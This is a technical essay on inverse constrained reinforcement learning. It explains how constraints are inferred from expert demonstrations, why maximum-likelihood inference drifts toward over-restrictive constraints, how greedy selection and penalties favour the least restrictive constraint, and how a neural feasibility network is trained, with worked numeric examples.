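# Regularizing Neural Constraint Learning from Demonstrations toward the Least Restrictive Constraint

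## How constraints are learned from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer unwritten rules from behaviour. The learner is given a task's goal and demonstrations by an expert, either a person or an already trained controller, and infers what the expert was avoiding. Most intended uses are in robot control and automated driving, where many rules are easy to follow but hard to write down. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars based on the traffic, the weather and social norms.

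Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) illustrate the idea with a cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an agent earns more reward the sooner it gets there. The lower bridge is the shorter route, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The learner trains in a simulator with no lion, so a policy trained there on reward alone would take the lower bridge, which would be fatal in the real world. Since the expert also wants reward, it presumably had a reason to pass up an easy way of getting more. The learner can therefore conclude from the expert's detour that the lower bridge is off limits, even without knowing why.

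In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) turn this into the general rule that actions the reward-maximizing policy takes but the expert does not are likely to be forbidden. For a perfect expert, the rule becomes a theorem, which Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. If the expert's route is the best of all permitted routes, any route that scores higher must break the constraint somewhere. The theorem does not identify where the violation occurs. A higher-scoring route may pass through fifty states of which one is forbidden, and most of the difficulty in ICRL comes from deciding which one.

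### Constrained decision problems

The setting is a Markov decision process, a model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the agent is in a state *s* (such as a cell on a map, or the positions and speeds of a robot's joints) and picks an action *a*. The model then gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function r(s, a) scores the choice. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state, and following it produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. The reward of a trajectory, r(τ), is the sum of the rewards at its steps, usually with later steps counting slightly less. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected r(τ).

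A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget to a Markov decision process. The cost might be 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, or might measure damage or fuel. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2025) credits the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

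A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which allows some cost as long as the average stays low. Soft constraints suit battery drain and wear and tear, the examples that Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use in *SB-TRPO*. They suit collisions poorly, because a policy that crashes once in a thousand runs can still meet a small positive budget. A budget of zero gives a hard constraint, under which the agent may never incur any cost.

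Much of the ICRL literature, including the work of Anwar and colleagues, deals with hard constraints. The size of a cost then doesn't matter, so the learner only needs to identify which state-action pairs carry one. These pairs form the constraint set. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which set out the formulation that later neural methods build on, illustrates this with a car. A general-purpose model of driving might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car and road, a speed limit rules out every state above 100 km/h and the engine rules out every action above 4 m/s². A constraint set can therefore include both illegal and physically impossible pairs, with no mathematical distinction between them. An action is also forbidden if it is certain to lead to a state with no permitted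 actions.

### Why the methods take the reward as given

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older and larger field, also starts from demonstrations but tries to recover the reward, and many different rewards can explain the same behavior. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. The ambiguity grows when both the reward and the constraints are unknown. An expert who takes the upper bridge may be avoiding a lion on the lower one, or may like the view. ICRL fixes the reward, so any behavior the reward cannot explain must come from a constraint.

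In many tasks, it is reasonable to assume that the reward is known. Anwar and colleagues observe that most instructions combine "do this" with a list of things not to do, and that the "do this" part is often simple to write as a reward. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) gives the shortest path and the shortest time as typical robotics rewards. Where no obvious formula exists, the learner can sometimes estimate the reward beforehand from unconstrained behaviour. Scobee and Sastry did so with recordings of people crossing an empty floor, before adding an obstacle.

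Assuming that the reward is known remains a strong assumption, because an error in the reward will lead the method to infer a constraint that does not exist. Zhang and colleagues still rely on a known reward in their main setting and list this as a limitation. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumption by grouping the demonstrations and estimating separate reward weights for each group, along with constraints that all groups share.

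A large enough penalty in the reward would also keep an agent off the lower bridge, but penalties and constraints lead to different behavior once the task changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the shortest route passes through a certain state and gives a reward of 10, the second-shortest avoids that state and gives 9, and the expert always takes the second. Either a prohibition on the state or a penalty of 1.2 for entering it would explain this choice. Suppose the second route gives only 8.6 in a new environment. An agent that learned the penalty now enters the state, because the shortest route is still worth 8.8 after the penalty, while an agent that learned the prohibition still goes around. The right behavior depends on whether the expert was obeying a rule or expressing a preference, and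 the original demonstrations fit both.

### A model of an imperfect expert

Real experts do not always take the best route, so the learner needs a model that tolerates some sloppiness. Most ICRL methods use the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues developed for learning rewards and tested on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. In their model two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and the likelihood grows exponentially with reward. Scobee and Sastry added the constraint:

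P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z, if every state-action pair in τ is permitted

P(τ) = 0, if τ contains a forbidden pair

Here Z is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how closely the expert pursues the reward. At β = 0 the expert picks among permitted trajectories at random, and as β grows its choices approach the optimal ones. The formula is exact only when the environment is deterministic, and is an approximation when outcomes are partly random.

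Some arithmetic on the two bridges shows how the model turns a detour into evidence. Let the lower bridge earn 10 and the upper bridge 9, with no other routes, and let β be 1. If both bridges are open, the expert should take the upper one about 27% of the time. Ten demonstrations in a row over the upper bridge would then have a probability of about two in a million. If the lower bridge is forbidden, Z loses its largest term, the upper bridge is the only route left, and the same ten demonstrations have a probability of 1. With a much more careless expert, at β = 0.1, the upper bridge should see 48% of the traffic anyway, and ten crossings in a row have a probability of about six in ten thousand. That still points to a prohibition, though far less strongly. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how much reward the expert gave up and on how seriously the expert takes reward in general.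 (Forbidding any other undemonstrated route would shrink Z as well, so the likelihood on its own has no taste for short lists of prohibitions.)

### The alternating loop

Comparing the expert with an unconstrained agent once is rarely enough, because closing off one shortcut tends to expose the next. ICRL methods therefore usually alternate between two problems:

1. Train a policy that maximizes the known reward under the constraint inferred so far. This is the nominal policy.
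2. Run the nominal policy and compare its trajectories with the expert's.
3. Update the constraint so that it forbids more of what the nominal policy does and the expert does not, while continuing to permit what the expert does.
4. Go back to the first step, and stop when the nominal policy behaves like the expert.

The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates the loop with an agent that seeks the shortest path to a goal on a small map. In the first round there is no constraint, and the agent goes straight to the goal. The expert did not take that path, so the learner marks a region on it as forbidden. In the second round the agent finds the next-best path, the learner marks a region on that one too, and so on until the agent's path matches the expert's. Kim and colleagues describe the same process as a game in which one player looks for rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows,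 and the other picks the constraint that penalizes this behaviour most relative to the expert's. In the neural versions the constraint is a network, and the third step adjusts its weights.

One advantage of alternating, according to Peng and Billard, is that each new batch of trajectories falls mostly near the edge of the current constraint, where new information is most useful. They also note a weakness: as the nominal policy improves, it starts to visit the same states as the expert, and the update then pushes those states towards both "forbidden" and "permitted". Their own method keeps only trajectories that clearly outscore the demonstration, on the grounds that these must have violated the true constraint. The loop also takes a lot of computation, since every round includes a reinforcement-learning problem, and Zhang and colleagues object that the policies in training may break the real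 constraint if they explore outside a simulator.

### Two kinds of error

The loop can end in perfect agreement with the expert and still find the wrong constraint. For example, in a three-by-three grid, an agent starts at S and wants to reach G in as few moves as possible, moving up, down, left or right. The expert goes up, along the middle row and down again, taking four moves even though G is only two moves away. Stars mark the other cells on the expert's path, and crosses mark forbidden cells.

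```
Constraint set A        Constraint set B

   .   .   .               X   X   X
   *   *   *               *   *   *
   S   X   G               S   X   G
```

Set A forbids one cell and set B forbids four. The starred path is the only shortest route under either set, so an expert who always takes the best permitted route would produce identical demonstrations. The cross between S and G forces the detour, while the crosses in the top row have no effect on the demonstrations because the shortest route would avoid that row anyway. Kim and colleagues note that when two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to break the tie. The choice matters when the task changes. If the goal moves to the top-right corner, an agent that has learned set A can reach it in four moves, but one that has learned set B cannot reach it.

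The learner adds three spurious prohibitions if it chooses B when A is true, and misses three prohibitions if it chooses A when B is true.

| | Learned constraint forbids the pair | Learned constraint permits the pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair is in truth forbidden** | Correct prohibition | Missed prohibition |
| **Pair is in truth permitted** | Spurious prohibition | Correct permission |

Papers often call these errors false negatives (missed) and false positives (spurious), but the rates they report can differ from the standard definitions. Scobee and Sastry's "false positive rate" is the share of learned prohibitions that are wrong, whereas the standard rate is the share of permitted pairs that the learner forbids. Soft constraints don't give a clear yes or no to count, so *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) counts a false positive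 where no constraint exists and the predicted probability of one is higher than the true probability.

Scobee and Sastry's method made both kinds of error when they divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. The method found the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered, and it forbade three squares that were free. The missed squares did little harm in that task, because the prohibitions the method found already made a walk through the rest of the obstacle unlikely. In a simulated grid, the same method failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an agent would rarely have had reason to make that move even without the ban, and its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. Missing such a prohibition is harmless as long as agents have no reason to violate it.

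Outside toy grids, researchers usually test a learned constraint by training a policy on it and running that policy in an environment where they know the true constraint, rather than by counting wrong pairs. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues records the violation rate, which is the probability that the policy breaks the true constraint in a trajectory, and the feasible reward, which is the reward the policy collects before its first violation. A high violation rate suggests missed prohibitions. A low feasible reward can result from either an early violation or an overcautious policy, but if there are hardly any violations, it suggests spurious prohibitions. Anwar and colleagues saw this pattern when they learned constraints on a simulated four-legged robot and applied them to two other robots, one of which was the same machine with two legs disabled. Under the constraints from two comparison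 methods, the new robots committed no violations but earned less than an agent trained without the constraints.

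## What makes a constraint the least restrictive one

An overcautious constraint can reduce a robot's reward without preventing any violation. ICRL methods therefore look for the least restrictive constraint, which is the one that forbids least among those that explain the demonstrations about equally well. This preference has to come from outside the maximum-entropy likelihood, which rises with almost every prohibition the learner adds. "Forbids least" also needs a definition, because it has at least four meanings, and they can conflict.

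### Why the likelihood rises with each prohibition

Scobee and Sastry treat all constraint sets as equally plausible before they see any data. By Bayes' rule, the most probable set is then the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. For N independent demonstrations τ₁, ..., τ_N and a constraint set C that permits them all, the likelihood is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(β r(τ₁)) × ... × exp(β r(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N

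The numerator depends only on the rewards of the demonstrations, so it is the same for every set that permits them all. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* that the likelihoods of such sets therefore differ only through Z(C), the sum over permitted trajectories. The set with the smallest Z(C) has the highest likelihood.

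Adding a prohibition to C that no demonstration breaks can only remove trajectories from the sum. Every term is positive, so Z(C) either falls or, if earlier prohibitions had already ruled out the same trajectories, stays the same, and the likelihood never goes down. A learner that keeps adding such prohibitions ends up forbidding every state-action pair absent from the demonstrations, so a robot under this constraint could only recombine steps it had already seen. Scobee and Sastry note that this is always an optimal solution if nothing limits the candidate sets, and Liu and colleagues call it trivial in their survey.

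More demonstrations help only if they show more behaviour. Once a demonstration uses a permitted pair, the learner can no longer forbid it. But an expert who always takes the single best route never uses the other permitted pairs, so the learner could still forbid them however often the expert repeats that route. A single demonstration that violates a prohibition also rules it out permanently. Scobee and Sastry's method needs every demonstration to respect a constraint, so one careless trajectory in a hundred can make it miss a real constraint.

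Maximum likelihood inference also tends toward restrictive constraints when actions have uncertain outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the method to constraints that cap the probability of entering a given state. The most likely cap is the lowest one that permits every demonstrated action. If the riskiest demonstrated action had a 5% chance of leading to the state, the learner would set the cap at about 5%, even if the expert would have accepted 10%.

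### Four routes and a price

In a small example, four routes lead to a goal, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Every demonstration takes the route worth 2, and β is 1. The table shows how much each prohibition raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, adding prohibitions in the order that raises it fastest.

| Forbidden routes | Z | Probability of the demonstrated route | Gain in log-likelihood per demonstration |
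|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.19 | 0.237 | |
| The route worth 3 | 11.11 | 0.665 | 1.03 |
| The routes worth 3 and 1 | 8.39 | 0.881 | 0.28 |
| The routes worth 3, 1 and 0 | 7.39 | 1 | 0.13 |

Only the prohibition on the best route explains why the expert passed up reward. The other two prohibitions gain some support because a noisy expert should occasionally have taken a worse route, and this expert never did.

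The learner can drop them by charging a price for each prohibition and accepting only those that gain more than they cost. Any price between 0.28 and 1.03 keeps the prohibition on the best route and no other. A price of 0.2 would also forbid the route worth 1, and a price above 1.03 would forbid nothing and leave the detour unexplained. Liu and colleagues write the idea as an objective that subtracts α|C|, where |C| is the size of the constraint set and α the price. (A price can also be read as a prior belief that prohibitions are rare.)

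The penalty has to grow with the number of demonstrations. The gains in the table are per demonstration, so ten demonstrations give total gains of 10.3, 2.8 and 1.3. A fixed total penalty of 1 would then be too small to exclude any of the three prohibitions.

The right penalty also depends on how careful the learner assumes the expert is. If β is 5 instead of 1, the gains become 5.0, 0.007 and 0.00005, and almost any penalty separates the useful prohibition from the others. A careful expert rarely takes a worse route anyway, so the absence of worse routes is only weak evidence that they are prohibited. If the learner assumes a careless expert but the demonstrations come from a careful one, it will mistake ordinary competence for obedience to extra rules.

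*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that needs no separate penalty on prohibitions. For each action the expert never takes, the rule compares the expert's reward with the reward an agent would get by taking that action once and then following the expert's policy. If the agent would get more, the action must lead to extra cost. Otherwise, it must lead to no extra cost. In the example with four routes, the rule forbids the route worth 3 and allows the routes worth 1 and 0. Only the first condition follows from the demonstrations, since the expert would still be optimal if the other actions were forbidden too. The second condition builds the preference for few prohibitions into the definition of a valid cost. Applying the rule requires knowing the expert's policy, which a learner has to estimate from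 a limited number of demonstrations.

### The greedy algorithm

Scobee and Sastry considered three ways to keep the constraint set small. One is to consider only a library of plausible constraints, drawn up from knowledge of the system. Another is to penalize size directly, as in the objective with α|C|, but the number of candidate sets is then enormous. On a nine-by-nine grid with eight possible moves, the cells and moves alone allow 2⁸⁹ combinations, or about 6 × 10²⁶. They chose to build the set one prohibition at a time, where each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature (such as the colour of a cell). The algorithm runs as follows:

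1. Start with no constraints.
2. Using the maximum-entropy model and the constraints found so far, calculate what share of trajectories would touch each candidate at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that a demonstration touches, and pick the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Calculate how much closer this prohibition would bring the model's trajectories to the demonstrated ones. If the improvement is no larger than a threshold, stop without adding it.
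5. Otherwise add it to the constraint set and return to step 2.

If a share Φ of trajectories touches a candidate, forbidding it multiplies Z by 1 − Φ, so the candidate with the largest share also gives the largest gain in likelihood. Each trajectory counts only once toward Φ, even if it touches the candidate several times. For example, an agent that waits in a cell for five steps still produces only one trajectory to rule out. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues would count all five visits, so Scobee and Sastry had to modify it.

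The measure of closeness in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With P_D for the observed frequencies of trajectories and P_C for the probabilities the model gives them under constraint set C, it is

D_KL(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(τ) log [P_D(τ) / P_C(τ)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the model gives a low probability to trajectories that occur often. In the four-route example, it starts at 1.44 and falls to 0.41, 0.13 and 0 as prohibitions accumulate. Each decrease equals the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration, so the threshold sets the minimum gain that each prohibition must provide. Scobee and Sastry preferred KL divergence to likelihood because the likelihood of a data set shrinks with every demonstration added, even when each one is equally probable.

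They settled on a threshold of 0.1. Forbidding a candidate lowers the divergence by −log(1 − Φ), so the algorithm forbids something undemonstrated only if more than about 9.5% of trajectories would touch it under the model. This threshold would be too low for the four-route example, where even the least useful prohibition lowers the divergence by 0.13, so the algorithm would forbid all three undemonstrated routes.

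Greedily adding prohibitions one at a time can miss the best combination. Finding that combination is a maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Scobee and Sastry prove that the greedy choice always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. The bound is 75% for two prohibitions and 70% for three. The theorem covers how much likely behaviour the prohibitions rule out, but does not establish whether they are true. A set that rules out more is a better fit, but as the likelihood argument shows, a better fit can come from adding spurious prohibitions.

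The algorithm also requires a list of states and a known model of the environment. Anwar and colleagues later removed both requirements by replacing the list with a neural network and adding a penalty that discourages prohibitions.

### Results on a grid and a floor

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with some green and blue cells. The agent travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one, moving straight or diagonally, and shorter paths earned more reward. The true constraints forbade a colour, certain moves and certain cells. Given 100 demonstrations sampled from the maximum-entropy model, the algorithm selected the colour constraint first, then a constraint on moves, then constraints on cells. Its selections agreed with the true constraints.

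The algorithm missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, and more demonstrations would not have revealed it. At a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm leaves out any ban that affects fewer than 9.5% of expected trajectories, however much data it has.

A larger share of the learned prohibitions were spurious when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations, averaging over ten independent samples for each setting. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the prohibitions were spurious even though the model's trajectories matched the demonstrations very closely.

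The threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so the protection against forbidding an allowed cell by chance has to come from collecting enough of them. Suppose the expert may enter a certain cell, and 10% of trajectories should cross it. Ten demonstrations will all miss the cell 35% of the time, and a hundred will all miss it about 0.003% of the time. In either case, if they all miss it, forbidding the cell gains 0.105, which is just enough to pass a threshold of 0.1.

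This may help explain the three spurious squares in the experiment with people walking around an obstacle. If each of the 16 volunteers had walked once, there would have been about a 19% chance that none of them crossed a given square that 10% of walks pass through. Scobee and Sastry used the same threshold of 0.1 in that experiment. They note that finding the parts of the obstacle that the algorithm missed would require a lower threshold, which could add more spurious squares.

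*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) tested a different method on the same grid. The method learns a penalty for each cell, move and colour, then converts each penalty into a probability that the item is forbidden. It worked best when it treated anything with a probability of at least 0.6 as forbidden. At that cut-off, it produced as few spurious prohibitions as the greedy algorithm, or fewer, and about the same KL divergence. A cut-off above 0.7 gave fewer spurious prohibitions but a worse match to the demonstrations, because the method forbade too little.

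Neither team reports a rate of missed prohibitions. Glazier and colleagues argue that this rate would be misleading. A block of forbidden cells in the upper left of the grid is far from any sensible path, so it doesn't affect the demonstrations, and a method that looks for a minimal set will leave it out. That is a fair reason not to fault the method for the omission. But a learner that forbids nothing also makes no spurious prohibitions, so the rate of spurious prohibitions they do report means little without the KL divergence.

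### Four meanings of "least restrictive"

The greedy algorithm counts each forbidden state, action or feature as one. Counting state-action pairs gives a different picture. A ban on one move applies in all 81 cells of the grid and so forbids 81 pairs, while a ban on one cell forbids at most eight. Other definitions do not count prohibitions at all. A constraint could be the least restrictive because it has:

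- the fewest forbidden pairs, which is how Liu and colleagues describe minimal constraints when states and actions are discrete;
- the smallest forbidden volume, such as floor area or a range of speeds, which is more useful in continuous spaces, where even a tiny region contains infinitely many pairs;
- the most permitted trajectories, which measures what the agent can still do from start to finish;
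- the least lost reward, which is the gap between the best permitted trajectory and the best one with no constraint.

If the expert is perfect, lost reward cannot distinguish between candidate constraint sets on the demonstrated task. Every set that explains the demonstrations makes the expert's route the best one permitted, so every such set loses the same amount of reward. The measure is useful only on other tasks, and the result then depends on the choice of tasks.

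Suppose a delivery robot goes from a loading dock to an office, and an expert always sends it by the street. The possible routes have these rewards:

| Route from dock to office | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hall, then east door | 9 |
| Hall, then west door | 8 |
| Street | 7 |
| Hall, then stairs | 5 |
| Yard, then east door | 4 |
| Yard, then west door | 3 |

The expert passes up the two best routes. The robot may be barred from the hall or from both doors, and either constraint leaves the street as the best route. A second errand, from the dock to a library, has two routes. Going through the hall and up the stairs earns 6, and going through the yard and the east door earns 2. The hall covers 40 square metres, and each door covers 1.

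| | Forbid the hall | Forbid both doors |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden places | 1 | 2 |
| Forbidden area | 40 m² | 2 m² |
| Permitted routes to the office | 3 | 2 |
| Best reward on the library errand | 2 | 6 |

Forbidding the hall is less restrictive by number of places and permitted routes, while forbidding the doors is less restrictive by area and lost reward. Small changes to the layout would change which measures agree. If the hall had two more slow exits leading to the office, forbidding the doors would permit four routes and forbidding the hall would permit three, but forbidding the hall would still rule out fewer places.

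With β at 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the greedy algorithm would forbid the hall, since both better routes pass through it, and then stop. Stocking and colleagues warn that a large region catches more trajectories than a small one and so accounts for more of the expert's apparent mistakes, which makes candidates of different sizes hard to compare. They recommend equal sizes, and in their test on a simulated pendulum they divided the range of angles and speeds into 100 equal cells. Counting cells and measuring volume then give the same answer. In the delivery example, equal cells would turn the hall into 40 squares, but a single square just inside the hall might then block both routes and beat the doors on both measures.

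Researchers in a neighbouring field have studied how to define permissiveness when the rules are already known. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute controllers that leave a machine as many options as possible while ensuring that any choice among them meets a stated requirement. In their example, a robot must give up one action to reach its goal in at most five moves on average, but none if the limit is 16. They assign a penalty to each blocked action, which can vary with the action's value.

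They then add up the penalties in two ways. A static penalty sums over all states, so blocking an action in a room nobody can reach counts as much as blocking it at the front door. A dynamic penalty weights each blocked action by the probability of reaching its state, taking the worst case over the permitted choices, so blocking actions in the unreachable room adds no penalty. Finding the most permissive controller is NP-hard with either penalty. Because the requirement is known in this setting, allowing an extra option can never violate it. A learner that infers its constraints lacks this guarantee, so any option it adds could be one that should be prohibited.

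### When several sets tie

Even under one definition, there may be more than one least restrictive set. If the only better route passes through cells A and B, and no demonstration enters either cell, forbidding A explains the detour as well as forbidding B.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) measured how far demonstrations can narrow the choice of constraints. Their method marks every cell on a demonstrated path as safe, generates lower-cost paths for the same task, and requires each of these to contain at least one forbidden cell. It does not use the maximum-entropy likelihood. They tested it on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where about 33.6 million constraint sets are initially possible.

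| Demonstrations | Sets left, using only the safe cells | Sets left, using the cheaper paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in only two cells. At least one of these cells is forbidden, and possibly both. No task on this grid has a better path through just one of the two cells, so more demonstrations cannot distinguish the three sets. Choosing the set with the fewest cells leaves a tie between two sets and rules out the third, which forbids both cells, without any evidence against it.

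The learner can avoid some ties by looking at small variations of a demonstration. Suppose a path of seven cells scores better than the demonstration, and its two ends are known to be safe. Any of the five middle cells could be forbidden, so the path rules out at most one in 32 of the possible sets of forbidden cells. If the learner changes only one point of the demonstrated path and the result scores better, the new point must be forbidden, which rules out up to half of the sets. Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea, generating higher-reward variations close to the demonstrations with a learned model of the environment so no robot has to try them.

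Chou and colleagues also propose forbidding only the cells that every consistent set forbids, which avoids choosing between tied sets. To test a cell, they assume it is safe and check whether any consistent set remains. If none does, the cell must be forbidden. Under their assumptions about how the grid fits the obstacle, this method never forbids a safe cell, but it can permit unsafe ones. In the five-by-five grid, a consistent set remains when either of the two doubtful cells is assumed safe, so the robot may enter both, even though a path through both must break the constraint.

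Chou and colleagues also prove that the method can identify a forbidden cell with certainty only if the cell lies within one time step's travel of the forbidden region's edge. A path that goes deeper has to cross the outer cells first, and any of those could be the forbidden one. In their experiments, the region guaranteed to be forbidden was usually much smaller than the true forbidden region.

To get a complete answer, they assumed the region was smooth and penalized differences between neighbouring cells. With simple dynamics, this recovered a U-shaped region without error. The penalty favours smooth regions rather than small ones, so it will fill a gap in an obstacle that a minimal set would leave open. For solid objects such as walls and furniture, smoothness may well be the better assumption.

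A learner can also assign probabilities to possible constraints instead of committing to one set, as Papadimitriou (2022) does in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*. Unlike a single constraint set, a probability distribution can express that at least one of the two doubtful cells is forbidden without specifying which.

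## The feasibility network and its penalty on prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm works through a list of candidate prohibitions, which is practical on a small grid but not on a robot. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner and common reinforcement-learning benchmark, has 18 numbers in its state and 6 in its action. Splitting each number into ten intervals would give 10²⁴ candidates. Anwar and colleagues instead use a neural network that takes a state-action pair and returns a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The network computes the feasibility function, ζ, and its weights are θ.

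### A product of permissions

The maximum-entropy model gives a trajectory zero probability if it contains any forbidden pair. The neural version softens this by multiplying the values of ζ along the trajectory:

ζ(τ) = ζ(s₁, a₁) × ζ(s₂, a₂) × ... × ζ(s_T, a_T)

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) over all trajectories. If every ζ is 0 or 1, this is the same model as before. Values in between make a trajectory less likely without ruling it out. In the two-bridge example, the rewards are 10 and 9, β is 1, and each bridge is treated as a single pair. With both bridges fully permitted, the model predicts that 73% of trajectories use the lower one. Reducing ζ to 0.1 on the lower bridge cuts its share to 21%.

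Intermediate values also compound, so an agent that waits five steps in a cell with ζ = 0.9 ends up with a product of 0.59.

The network evaluates one pair at a time, so it can represent "never enter the kitchen" but not "never enter the kitchen twice", unless the state records earlier visits.

### From the likelihood to a training signal

With N demonstrations, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ [β r(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log Z(θ)

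Training needs the gradient of L, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. The rewards of the demonstrations do not depend on θ, so the first part contributes only the average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations. The second part takes two steps. Differentiating log Z(θ) gives

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ∇ζ(τ) dτ

The chain rule for logarithms then allows ∇ζ(τ) to be replaced with ζ(τ) ∇ log ζ(τ). That puts exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z(θ) inside the integral, which is just P(τ), so the integral is an average over the trajectories the model predicts. The result is

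∇L(θ) = (expert average of ∇ log ζ(τ)) − (nominal-policy average of ∇ log ζ(τ))

The learner can estimate both averages from samples, so it no longer needs a list of states or a model of how the environment responds to actions, only somewhere to run the nominal policy.

The formula is easier to read if each state-action pair has its own adjustable value of ζ. Since log ζ(τ) is a sum over steps, the gradient with respect to log ζ(s, a) equals the expert's average number of visits to the pair minus the nominal policy's. If the expert visits a pair three times per trajectory and the nominal policy visits it five times, the gradient is −2, which lowers ζ there. If both visit it equally often, or neither visits it, the gradient is zero. On their conference poster, Anwar and colleagues loosely describe the objective as matching the average soft cost of the expert and the learner.

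### Training the nominal policy

The second average calls for trajectories with the probabilities P(τ). In practice, Anwar and colleagues train a policy to maximize reward with a cap on its expected cost, where the cost of a trajectory is 1 − ζ(τ) and b is the budget:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[r(τ)] + (1/β) H(π) − λ (E[1 − ζ(τ)] − b)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its behaviour is, and λ sets how heavily cost is penalized. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, adjusts π. λ rises when the expected cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is under it.

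The constraint is meant to be hard, but the budget b has to be slightly above zero. The network's last layer is a sigmoid, whose output is always strictly between 0 and 1, so every trajectory has some cost and no policy can meet a budget of exactly zero. An earlier version of the paper set b to 0.01 and also tried larger budgets on the two bridges. The agent did worse at higher budgets, and at b = 1 it earned no meaningful reward. The cost 1 − ζ(τ) is always below 1, so a budget of 1 imposes no limit. The published settings nevertheless list a budget of 0.0, under which λ can only rise.

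Even a limit of 0.01 is very strict for a long task if it applies literally to 1 − ζ(τ). HalfCheetah's trajectories last 1,000 steps, so staying below the limit would require a typical ζ of about 0.99999 at each step. However, the published settings include a separate network that estimates future costs with a discount of 0.99 per step, which suggests that the policy update adds up a cost for each time step instead.

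The capped policy also avoids doubtful pairs more strictly than the likelihood formula assumes. For the two bridges, with ζ = 1 on the upper one and a budget of 0.01:

| ζ on the lower bridge | Share of lower-bridge trajectories under P(τ) | Largest share the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 71% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 1.1% |

The strength of the push that lowers log ζ at the lower bridge equals the share of trajectories that use the bridge. At ζ = 0.5, the formula gives a push of 0.58, but samples from the capped policy would give at most 0.02. ζ can therefore stop falling at an intermediate value, because the policy already avoids the bridge almost entirely.

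To prove that the capped policy has the right distribution, Anwar and colleagues set λ to zero for trajectories within the budget and to infinity for the others, but the training procedure uses a single λ for all trajectories. The resulting distributions agree if every ζ(τ) is close to 0 or 1, but may differ a lot early in training.

The entropy term affects how much the learner forbids. The earlier version gave it weights between 0.01 and 0.21, while the published settings use zero, which corresponds to a perfect expert. A policy trained with zero weight is unlikely to sample routes worse than the expert's, so the likelihood has little effect on those routes. In the example with four routes, this would remove most of the support for forbidding the routes worth 1 and 0. Some of the method's permissiveness may therefore come from this setting rather than from the penalty on prohibitions.

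### Reusing old trajectories

Training a new policy after every adjustment of ζ would be slow. Anwar and colleagues instead adjust ζ up to ten times per round with the same nominal trajectories, and correct for their age with importance weights. If θ_old denotes the weights when the trajectories were sampled, each trajectory counts in proportion to

ω(τ) = ζ_θ(τ) / ζ_θ_old(τ)

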